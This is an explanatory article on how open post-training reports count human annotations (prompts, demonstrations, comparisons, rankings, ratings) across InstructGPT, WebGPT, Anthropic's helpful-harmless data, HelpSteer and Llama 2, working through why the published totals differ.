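# Counts of human annotations disclosed in open post-training reports

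## What do post-training reports count as a human annotation?

Post-training is everything done to a language model after it has learned to predict text, to make it follow instructions and behave as its developer intends. Before post-training, the model is known as a base model. Developers have trained it on very large amounts of writing from the web to predict the next piece of text, so it simply continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 produced the name George W. Bush and then ran on into governors, senators and calendar entries. Tülu 3, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

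A human annotation is a recorded act in which a person writes an answer for the model to imitate, or chooses, ranks, rates or corrects the model's answers, whether to train the model or to test it. Some developers publish how many annotations they used, with figures ranging from tens of thousands to more than a million. These figures are hard to compare because one developer counts prompts and another counts judgements.

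### Where people come into the process

Later developers built on the three-step training sequence that OpenAI described for its InstructGPT model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). A team of about 40 contractors did the human work.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the contractors wrote answers to prompts and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, the model produced several answers to the same prompt and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered a new set of prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Nobody judged those answers individually, and Ouyang and colleagues state that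 the dataset for this step, prompts from OpenAI's customers, has no human labels. After training, the contractors rated the finished models' answers to a set of test prompts.

Developers have since added shortcuts and new stages. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Each record in such a dataset contains a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, which *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, writes as (q, y⁺, y⁻). People can supply the preference, but the format doesn't require them to.

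In a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check, not a person, decides whether the model has solved a mathematics problem or programming task. People may still write the problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications, so human data can enter in several rounds and a single published total may combine them all.

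To interpret any published count, a reader therefore needs to know which unit it uses, at which stage of filtering the developer counted the items, and who or what made them.

### The unit

The table lists the units these reports usually count. Its examples all come from one invented case, in which a paid worker helps train a model to give household advice.

| Unit | What it is | Invented example |
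|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text that goes to the model | "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" |
| Demonstration | A prompt with an answer that a person wrote for the model to imitate | The worker writes four sentences about cold water and patience |
| Comparison | A human judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better | One answer recommends cold water, the other boiling water; the worker picks cold |
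| Ranking | A human ordering of several answers to one prompt | The worker puts four answers in order from best to worst |
| Rating | A score that one person gives one answer, on one or more scales | The worker gives the cold-water answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness |
| Edited answer | A model's answer after a person has corrected it | The worker changes "boiling" to "cold" and leaves the rest alone |
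| Dialogue turn | One message to the model, with its reply | The worker adds that the stain is a week old, and the model answers again |

Most of these units can be converted into another when the training data is prepared. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons. An edited answer can serve as a demonstration, or as the winner in a comparison with the unedited version. Ratings can become comparisons too. According to Lambert, the public dataset UltraFeedback was converted by pairing the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. The resulting data looks like choices between two answers, although no annotator compared the two directly.

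Comparisons and ratings are also easy to confuse because annotators often record both as a single number. A worker who enters "2" may be scoring one answer or reporting how strongly she prefers one answer over another. Developers who collect the strength of a preference often discard it before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

Dialogues can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose the worker in the table asks three questions in one conversation, each time choosing between two replies from the model and continuing from the one she picked. She has had one conversation and made three comparisons. If the developer splits the dialogue by turn, the dataset gains three examples, and the third includes all of the earlier conversation in its prompt. Lambert notes that a preference normally attaches only to the final turn, in which case the same conversation would yield one example.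 Reports that count "dialogues" and reports that count "examples" may therefore give different numbers for the same amount of work.

How far the choice of unit can move a number is clearest in a study that had nothing to do with building an assistant. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, wanted to know how similar language models' answers to open-ended requests are, and whether automatic scoring agrees with people when several answers are equally good. They took 50 prompts, selected 15 distinct answers to each, and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. The work comes to

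- 50 prompts,
- 50 × 15 = 750 answers, or
- 50 × 15 × 25 = 18,750 ratings.

All of these figures are correct, and the largest is 375 times the smallest. The researchers also formed 10 pairs of answers for each prompt and had 25 people compare each pair, which adds 12,500 comparisons. Their headline figure of 31,250 human annotations is the sum of the ratings and the comparisons. The dataset is also known for its 26,070 open-ended prompts, which the researchers drew from real conversations with chatbots, but fewer than one in 500 of those prompts received the ratings.

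Jiang and colleagues needed 25 ratings on each of the 750 answers because they were studying disagreement between people, so the total of 18,750 is not inflated. A developer with the same budget who wanted to train a reward model would probably collect ratings on many more answers, from perhaps three people each. Both would report 18,750 ratings, but the two datasets would suit quite different purposes.

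The count can depend on the unit even when there aren't several raters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a publicly available base model. The supervised fine-tuning data contains 9.01 million samples, or 66.7 million conversational turns, of which the model learns to imitate 23.5 million. The paper is unusually helpful in publishing all three figures.

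### Collected, kept and used

Developers discard some of the judgements annotators make, and may train on only some of those they keep. Readers can trace how the count falls in the documentation of two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When the three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, which brought the average to 3.41 ratings per answer. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, removed the work of people it judged unreliable, and the researchers then dropped about a tenth of the samples, on which raters still disagreed too much. Together, these steps removed roughly half of all the annotations.

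The remaining data had 10,681 prompts with two answers each, or 21,362 rated answers. If three ratings were kept for every answer, the dataset rests on about 64,000 ratings, and the annotators must have made roughly 128,000 in total. Each rating covers five scales, so the kept ratings contain about 320,000 separate scores. Wang and colleagues advertise "only ten thousand response pairs" and call this an order of magnitude fewer than older datasets. That is a fair count of pairs but a weaker measure of human effort, since several people rated each pair.

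The team trained the reward model on 95 percent of the data, going through it twice, and set aside the other 5 percent to check the model's progress. Such repetition is common, and it can make the number of examples processed during training larger than the number of distinct examples in the data.

For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They threw out any pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements closest to one another, then discarded the pair if those three were still far apart and averaged them otherwise. This left 40,476 pairs with three judgements each, or about 121,000 judgements in all. The published data includes ties, where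 the average rounded to zero, but the researchers left these out when they trained their reward models, so 40,476 overstates the number of pairs they used for training.

Filtering changes the measured agreement between annotators as well as the size of the dataset. HelpSteer2 reports agreement on helpfulness using a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.465 in the first batches, 0.706 after better instructions and quality control, and 0.791 after the researchers removed samples with large disagreements in a final step. They acknowledge that some of those disagreements reflected real differences of taste.

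Few developers document this closely how much data they discard, and the amounts can be large. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. A count of annotations collected would include that data, unlike a count of annotations used, so the two should be kept separate even when a report gives only one.

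### Who made the item

Different parts of a training data item can have different authors. In HelpSteer2, more than 95 percent of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users voluntarily shared their conversations. Language models wrote most of the answers, and human annotators wrote 5.9 percent of them. Paid annotators then rated the answers. The label "human" is therefore accurate for the prompts and ratings but not for most of the answers.

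The ratings in HelpSteer2 are commissioned annotation, because the developer asked for them, chose the annotators through a supplier and gave them written guidelines. Preferences can also come from people under no such arrangement, such as visitors to the website LMArena, now called Arena, which shows them two answers from anonymous models and invites them to vote for the better one. Each vote has the form of a comparison, but visitors bring their own prompts and apply their own standards, and the votes mainly serve to rank models on a public leaderboard. Arena's operators write that these preferences have already changed how developers train their models. When visitors pick two models by name, Arena stores their votes for research and leaves them out of the rankings. Chatbot companies collect similar signals in their products, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two replies at once,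 and Lambert points out that some use them for training and others only for evaluation. Adding such votes to commissioned comparisons would produce a large total with no clear meaning.

Models can also judge answers. In their survey of public preference datasets, Wang and colleagues separate datasets with human annotators from UltraFeedback and Nectar, where OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed the answers, and from collections such as Skywork-Preference that combine both kinds of data. All of them can supply a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, so readers cannot tell from the records alone whether a person or a model chose the better answer.

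Some preference labels are assigned without a person comparing the answers. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can give a model the request once with the rule about the letter and once without it, then label the first poem as preferred and the second as rejected. A reward model trained on human comparisons can also score any number of new answers. Those scores depend on human judgement, but people made only the original comparisons, so only those belong in a count of annotations.

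Stage names don't show whether a team collected new human annotations either. The last stage in *Rufus-Air* is called "RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation at any point. Every prompt and answer in their 9.01 million fine-tuning samples came from 17 public datasets, several of which already contained answers written by other models. Others had already collected any human work in those datasets, so counting it as Amazon's would count it twice.

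## How many annotations did InstructGPT and the papers before it use?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 12,725 demonstrations and on rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. It had already trained two narrower models on human judgements, one to summarise Reddit posts and one to answer questions using a web browser. Anthropic published a large set of comparisons about a month after the InstructGPT paper. Researchers have reused the data from these three other projects many times, often quoting totals that differ from those in the original papers.

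### Three sets of comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They released 64,832 comparisons, in each of which a paid worker chose the better of two summaries of the same post. Usually only one worker judged each pair, because the team wanted to cover as many different pairs as possible, but this made the judgements less reliable. Workers agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. A single worker's choice also matched the researchers' choice 72 percent of the time, while the majority choice of three workers matched it 77 percent of the time.

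The team trained each generation of the reward model on all the labels collected so far. The published label counts add up to 10,790 for the first generation, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and 64,709 for the last. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts and didn't commission any writing. After filtering, 123,169 posts with such summaries remained.

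OpenAI had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 to summarise text, using 60,000 "four-way comparisons" in which a worker picked the best of four summaries. Each pick ranks one summary above three others, so the 60,000 picks contain 180,000 pairwise results. The figures of 60,000 and 64,832 are therefore in different units.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and write answers with references. They collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. Each demonstration was an entire browsing session in which the contractor searched, opened pages, quoted passages and then wrote an answer. A session took about 15 minutes on average.

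A comparison took about 10 minutes on average. At the average time per task, the demonstrations took about 1,550 hours in total and the comparisons about 3,600. The full comparison procedure asked contractors to rate the trustworthiness of the references and mark how well they supported each claim before giving a verdict, but for most of the project contractors could skip most of these steps in nine out of ten comparisons. Only the verdict (better, worse or equally good) went into training.

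Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The team had originally made many of the training comparisons to test different versions of the model, and reused them for training so as not to waste them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Anthropic's dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In "red-teaming" conversations, where they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The paper gives rounded counts for three phases of collection:

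| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An initial model, before any training on these comparisons | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Models that generated several replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest (rejection sampling) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning and updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

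The total is about 162,000 comparisons. A conversation typically contained four comparisons, which suggests roughly 40,000 conversations. The total excludes the messages that workers wrote to the model, one for each comparison. The dataset contains no demonstrations because Anthropic did not fine-tune this model on human-written answers.

The three teams also handled close calls differently. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest level of preference. Their workers therefore judged more pairs than the 162,000 in the dataset, but the paper doesn't give the number the team dropped. Nakano and colleagues kept ties and trained the reward model to give each tied answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Stiennon and colleagues kept low-confidence judgements after finding that including them made the reward model more accurate.

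### One dataset, several totals

Later papers that reuse these datasets report different counts. The table below compares the original counts with those in Meta's Llama 2 report (2023) and in four papers on training methods: *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

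| Dataset | Comparisons | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 64,832 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Summarisation | 176,625 | Llama 2 report |
| Summarisation | 179,000 | *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* |
| Summarisation | 193,841 | *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* |
| WebGPT | 21,548 | Nakano and colleagues, all comparisons collected |
| WebGPT | 19,578 | Nakano and colleagues, comparisons released; also *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* |
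| WebGPT | 13,333 | Llama 2 report |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* |
| Anthropic | about 162,000 | Bai and colleagues, sum of rounded figures |
| Anthropic | 169,352 | *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* and *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* |
| Anthropic | 115,092 | *RLHF Workflow* |

The summarisation figures differ by a factor of three, mostly because the figure of 179,000 includes validation data as well as training data. A copy of the released data on the platform Baselight has 92,858 comparisons marked for training and 86,086 marked for validation, or 178,944 in total. Meta's figure is only 2,319 below that total, so it probably includes both parts as well.

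The survey's total is 14,897 higher than the number of comparisons in that copy. The release also contains two tables of ratings, in which workers scored single summaries. One has 8,585 rows. The survey's total probably includes these ratings, although the whole dataset is listed there as pairwise.

The training part alone still exceeds the count in the original paper by 28,026. Repeated judgments could explain some of the gap, because each row in the copy records one worker's choice, so a pair that three workers judged would take up three rows. But Stiennon and colleagues drew only 10 to 20 percent of each worker's questions from a shared pool, so fewer than 19,000 of the 92,858 rows could be repeats. The rest of the gap is unexplained.

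The WebGPT count drops from 21,548 to 19,578 because OpenAI released only the comparisons it had marked as suitable for training a reward model. The further drop to about 13,000 may come from ties, which are in the released data but can't be used by a training method that needs a winner and a loser. This is a guess, because WebGPT doesn't give the number of ties.

The largest figure for Anthropic's data, 169,352, probably includes a test set. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* reports 160,000 training examples, of which 118,000 are helpful and 42,000 harmless. Bai and colleagues normally set aside 5 percent of their data for testing, and taking 5 percent off the largest figure leaves about 160,900. The smallest figure, 115,092, is close to the number of helpfulness comparisons alone. *RLHF Workflow* reports deleting noisy samples from the datasets it used, so it probably took only the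 helpfulness part and removed a few thousand items.

### What InstructGPT's dataset table counts

The InstructGPT paper is often the nearest thing to a public account of how OpenAI trained its early chat models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what large developers have published about this stage of training and lists the paper as the most relevant documentation for GPT-3.5. Its counts, however, describe the versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained for their research. They come from this table, to which the last column adds what OpenAI's contractors did with each prompt:

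| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Training prompts | Validation prompts | What contractors did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Contractors | 11,295 | 1,550 | Wrote an answer |
| Demonstrations | Customers | 1,430 | 103 | Wrote an answer |
| Rankings | Contractors | 6,623 | 3,488 | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Rankings | Customers | 26,584 | 14,399 | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Customers | 31,144 | 16,185 | Nothing |

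All the numbers in the table are prompt counts. The training columns add up to 77,076, but 40 percent of those prompts belong to the reinforcement learning step, which used no human labels. The language model generated about 256,000 answers in that step, or roughly eight per prompt.

In a passage on languages, the paper mentions a dataset of about 110,000 items. It would be a mistake to quote this figure as a number of human annotations, because it is close to the total of all training and validation prompts, 112,801, and contractors did not label 47,329 of those.

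The column on who wrote the prompts can also be misread. Customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts in the ranking dataset, but contractors ranked the answers. The customers had typed their prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's interface for trying out its models, where OpenAI notified them that it could use their data for training. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer.

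Customers wrote 80 percent of the ranking prompts, so they strongly influenced what the reward model learned about, while contractors decided which answers were better. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these two groups could want different things. The contractors saw only the text of the prompt and couldn't see where the customer would use the answer.

The proportions are reversed for demonstrations, where contractors wrote 89 percent of the prompts and all of the answers. OpenAI needed contractors to write prompts at the start because customers rarely sent its older models direct instructions. Some of the prompts were "few-shot" prompts, which contain an instruction and several solved examples. In one illustration from the paper, the instruction is to give the sentiment of a tweet, and the solved examples are tweets that the contractor has labelled "Positive" or "Negative".

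OpenAI turned each of these into several demonstrations. If a contractor had written six tweets with labels, the team could make six training examples, each with five labeled tweets in the prompt and the label of the sixth as the answer to imitate. The paper also describes drawing different sets of examples from the same instruction. The total of 12,725 demonstrations is therefore higher than the number of separate tasks contractors wrote. OpenAI did not publish the number of original instructions, so the size of the difference is unknown.

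The lengths of the texts are consistent with this account. OpenAI measured them in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The figures combine training and validation data.

| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Average prompt | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 12,845 | 437 tokens | 38 tokens | 18 tokens |
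| Customers | 1,533 | 153 tokens | 88 tokens | 39 tokens |

Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts are no longer than 18 tokens, or about 13 words. A one-word label for a tweet and a full story about a frog each count as one demonstration. All 14,378 answers total about 620,000 tokens, or some 470,000 words, and less of this is original writing if the recombined examples repeat any answers. This is a small amount of text for a step that visibly changed the model's behaviour, though contractors also wrote most of the prompts, which are much longer.

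### From rankings to comparisons

For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI chose rankings because they are a faster way to collect comparisons. A ranking of K answers contains one comparison for every possible pair, which gives

K × (K − 1) / 2

comparisons. Each answer can be paired with K − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting the same pair twice. The table applies the formula to all 33,207 training prompts, as if contractors had ranked the same number of answers every time.

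| Answers ranked (K) | Comparisons per prompt | Comparisons for 33,207 prompts | Possible orders (K!) | Most information per ranking, log₂(K!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 | 720 | 9.5 bits |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 | 5,040 | 12.3 bits |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

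OpenAI did not publish how often it used each value of K, so the number of comparisons was between 199,242 and 1,195,452 before OpenAI removed ties. Ouyang and colleagues describe the number of comparisons only as an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts. Contractors could mark answers as tied, and the instructions encouraged this when two seemed about equally good. OpenAI dropped these pairs before training, which lowers the total by an unknown amount.

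These comparisons aren't independent. If a contractor places answer A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. The last two columns of the table show how much this matters. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so six independent comparisons could carry six bits and have 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. But four answers have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The other 40 outcomes are contradictory, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A ranking of four answers without ties therefore carries at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits.

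The redundancy grows with the length of the ranking. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons but at most 18.5 bits of information, about half a bit per comparison. Over all 33,207 prompts, the upper limit is between 152,000 and 613,000 bits, depending on K. The actual amount is lower, because some orders were more likely than others beforehand. For example, a contractor who ranks a plainly nonsensical answer last tells the developer very little. Contractors also agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison, to save money.

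Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When they shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples closely but did worse on new ones. Each answer appeared in up to K − 1 comparisons, so one pass already exposed the model to the same text several times. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. It also averaged the error over them:

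loss = −1 / (K(K − 1)/2) × the sum of log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is a function that converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer is better. The sum runs over all pairs in the ranking. The division at the front gives a prompt with nine ranked answers the same weight as a prompt with four, although the prompt with nine has six times as many comparisons. In this respect, OpenAI's training method treated the prompt, with its ranking, as the basic unit.

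The most defensible summary of this dataset is therefore 33,207 rankings of four to nine answers each. Converting the rankings to pairwise comparisons, which gives 332,070 if each ranking has five answers, helps describe the training data, but the result shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 162,000 without explanation. Anthropic's workers saw a new pair of replies at each turn, so none of their choices followed logically from the others. The same caution applies to Llama 2, whose total of about 1.4 million also counts direct comparisons between two answers.

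In its labelling interface, OpenAI also asked contractors to score each of these answers from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content, before ranking them. If contractors did this for every answer in the training set, they gave between 132,828 and 298,863 individual ratings, none of which appear in the dataset table.

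## How did Llama 2 reach 1.4 million comparisons?

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, the chat model it released in July 2023, by commissioning a larger batch every week for fourteen weeks. It commissioned only 27,540 demonstrations, or about one for every 51 comparisons. Meta released the model's weights but not the human data used to train it.

### Why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations

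Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public datasets of instructions and answers, but found many of them too uniform and too poor in quality to train a chat assistant (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). The team set aside millions of these examples, used a much smaller number that it had commissioned from data suppliers, and got notably better results. Annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. The published examples include a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements and a polite refusal to write a brutal, foul-mouthed roast.

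The team then compared annotators' answers with the newly fine-tuned model's answers by hand for 180 examples. The model's answers were often competitive with the annotators'. Meta concluded that it could put more of its annotation effort into comparisons, and it stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

This check is weak evidence on its own, because it covered the equivalent of only 0.65 percent of the demonstrations, the people building the model did the judging, and they didn't publish how many of the 180 the model won. Thomas Scialom, who was responsible for Llama 2's annotation budget, gave a stronger account to the podcast Latent Space in 2024. He had first planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and only a few comparisons. A few weeks into the project, the model's answers were better than the annotators' most of the time. He suspected that the annotators were bad, but after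 looking at the answers himself, he decided that the model was good. He also recalled commissioning about 10,000 demonstrations, though he was probably misremembering the 27,540 in the report.

Meta switched entirely to comparisons in its safety work as well, after a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers. By then, the model was already writing safe replies that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta also collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, to teach the model that the right answer to a question can depend on when someone asks it. Touvron and colleagues don't state whether the count of 27,540 includes these.

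Cost was another reason. On the Super Data Science Podcast (*SDS 713*, 2023), Scialom said that choosing between two answers takes far less time than writing one. He added that with an unlimited budget, he might still have preferred demonstrations, which most researchers around him considered the gold standard when the project began.

The Llama 2 team came to think that comparisons also had an advantage in quality over written answers. Annotators vary, and even good ones make mistakes. A model that imitates their answers learns some of those mistakes and can't become better than the best annotator. But people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Scialom, for example, said he would struggle to write a haiku about language models but could easily say which of two he preferred.

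This argument is less obvious for programming, where people can check whether an answer is correct. Scialom told Latent Space that one would expect human-written solutions to work better there, but he thought comparisons still generally gave better results because they were cheaper and easier to collect in large numbers. Llama 2 provides no evidence either way, because Meta commissioned no annotation for code, reasoning or multilingual ability. Its 1.4 million comparisons cover helpfulness and safety in ordinary, mostly English conversation.

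### What the worker did

For each comparison, the procedure was as follows:

1. The worker wrote a prompt. In the safety part of the project, the prompt was meant to provoke an unsafe answer.
2. Two variants of the model answered it. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, so that the two answers would differ more.
3. The worker picked the better answer, using separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Ties were not allowed.
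4. The worker graded the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

Meta asked annotators to choose between two answers to each prompt because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. OpenAI's contractors had ranked up to nine answers to a single prompt.

Unlike many developers, Meta used the strength of the preference in training. Its reward model learned from OpenAI's formula, applied to one pair at a time and with one term added:

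loss = −log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − m)

The new term is the margin m, which in one version was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest grade. A larger margin pushes the reward model to put more distance between the two scores. These margins raised accuracy on the helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5 to 63.0 percent, and tripling them gave 62.9 percent.

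Safety comparisons also included a label for whether each answer was safe. In 18 percent, the preferred answer was safe and the other was unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47 percent and unsafe in 35 percent. Meta excluded any comparison in which a worker preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, but didn't publish how many it removed.

The total of 1,418,091 does not count these safety labels separately. When Meta used them to train the safety reward model to also tell safe answers from unsafe ones, the share of unsafe answers the model caught rose from 73.0 to 90.4 percent.

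It is not certain how many people judged each pair. Nathan Lambert wrote in *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that Meta used a consensus of three votes per pair, which would mean more than 4.2 million individual judgements. However, Touvron and colleagues mention three annotators only when they describe how they evaluated their models. They describe the comparison task as one worker writing the prompt and making the choice, so one judgement per comparison is the safer reading.

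The number of conversations is also uncertain. Dialogues averaged 3.9 turns, so if workers made one comparison at every turn, the 1.4 million comparisons came from about 364,000 conversations. The text lengths are consistent with this. An average example contains about as much text as three average turns, as expected if many comparisons came partway through a conversation.

### Fourteen weekly batches

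Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because Llama 2-Chat kept changing. A reward model trained on an old version's answers can become unreliable when a new version answers differently. The team used each batch to improve the reward model, used the reward model to improve Llama 2-Chat, and had the improved Llama 2-Chat write answers for workers to compare. Meta trained five successive versions this way.

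The team also had the previous version answer some of the new prompts alongside the latest one. Workers' choices between the two showed how often the latest version won, at no extra cost, so the same comparison could help train one model and test another.

In the table, an "example" is the conversation up to that point plus one of the two answers. The cumulative share is calculated from the batch sizes.

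| Batch | Comparisons | Cumulative share | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 0.4% | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 1.6% | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.7% | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 6.3% | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 9.8% | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 13.8% | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 19.8% | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
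| 8 | 95,235 | 26.5% | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 35.5% | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 45.1% | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 54.8% | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 67.5% | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 82.4% | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 100% | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |
| All | 1,418,091 | | 3.9 | 799 | 234 |

The last four batches contain 55 percent of the comparisons, and the last one is larger than Anthropic's whole dataset of about 162,000. Touvron and colleagues say the batches grew because Meta brought in more annotators over time and the annotators became faster as they got used to the work.

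The average example also grew longer, by a factor of 1.84 between the first batch and the last. The last batch had 45 times as many comparisons, so it contained about 83 times as much text. The model's answers became 63 percent longer over this period, while the average number of turns per dialogue barely changed, from 4.4 to 4.3. Touvron and colleagues link the longer examples to a deliberate effort to collect more conversations with several turns, but that can't be the main explanation for the whole period.

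The 83-fold increase is in the text the reward model had to process. The amount workers had to read grew somewhat less, since someone on the fourth turn of a conversation had already read the first three. Counting only the two new answers, workers read 319 tokens per comparison in the first batch and 518 in the last, so their total reading grew about 73-fold.

The pairs of answers in all fourteen batches contain about 664 million tokens, or roughly 500 million words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 33,000 hours, about nine times as long as OpenAI's contractors spent on all the WebGPT comparisons. This estimate excludes the time Meta's workers needed to write prompts and choose between the answers.

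In Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, a podcast episode from January 2024, Lambert described a common belief among developers that the first batch of comparisons has little training value by the time the fifth arrives, because it contains answers from an outdated model. Even if Meta had discarded its first five batches, it would have lost less than 10 percent of its comparisons. The team also set aside 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. These test examples made up almost a fifth of the first batch but only about 1 percent of the whole collection.

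### Did the later comparisons teach the model less?

As Llama 2-Chat improved, the share of comparisons that workers marked "negligibly better/unsure" rose sharply from batch to batch, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues show this in a chart without giving the percentages, and explain that workers increasingly had to choose between two equally good answers.

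Such choices are difficult to learn from. Meta tested how often its reward models agreed with the worker's choice, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time:

| Worker's grade | Safety reward model on safety test | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
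| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models were only about five percentage points more accurate than chance. The annotators may have been choosing almost at random, or they may have seen real differences that the reward models failed to learn. Their choices probably involved a good deal of randomness, because they also agreed with one another less often on similar answers. Touvron and colleagues add that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, and pairs with clear differences were becoming a smaller part of each batch.

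The close calls also affect how developers' totals compare. Anthropic dropped them from its dataset, whereas Meta kept them. If Meta had followed Anthropic's rule, its total would have been lower, and the later batches would have shrunk the most.

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the weekly data. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. Touvron and colleagues took this as a sign that more annotation would bring further improvement. A year later, Latent Space asked Scialom whether he now knew how much human data a developer needs. He said he did not, but that the benefits were "not plateauing yet".

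These findings are compatible because a model can learn less from each comparison in later batches but still learn more from each batch as a whole, if the batches grow fast enough. If the share of "significantly better" choices had halved between the first batch and the last, the last batch would still have contained about 22 times as many of them as the first.

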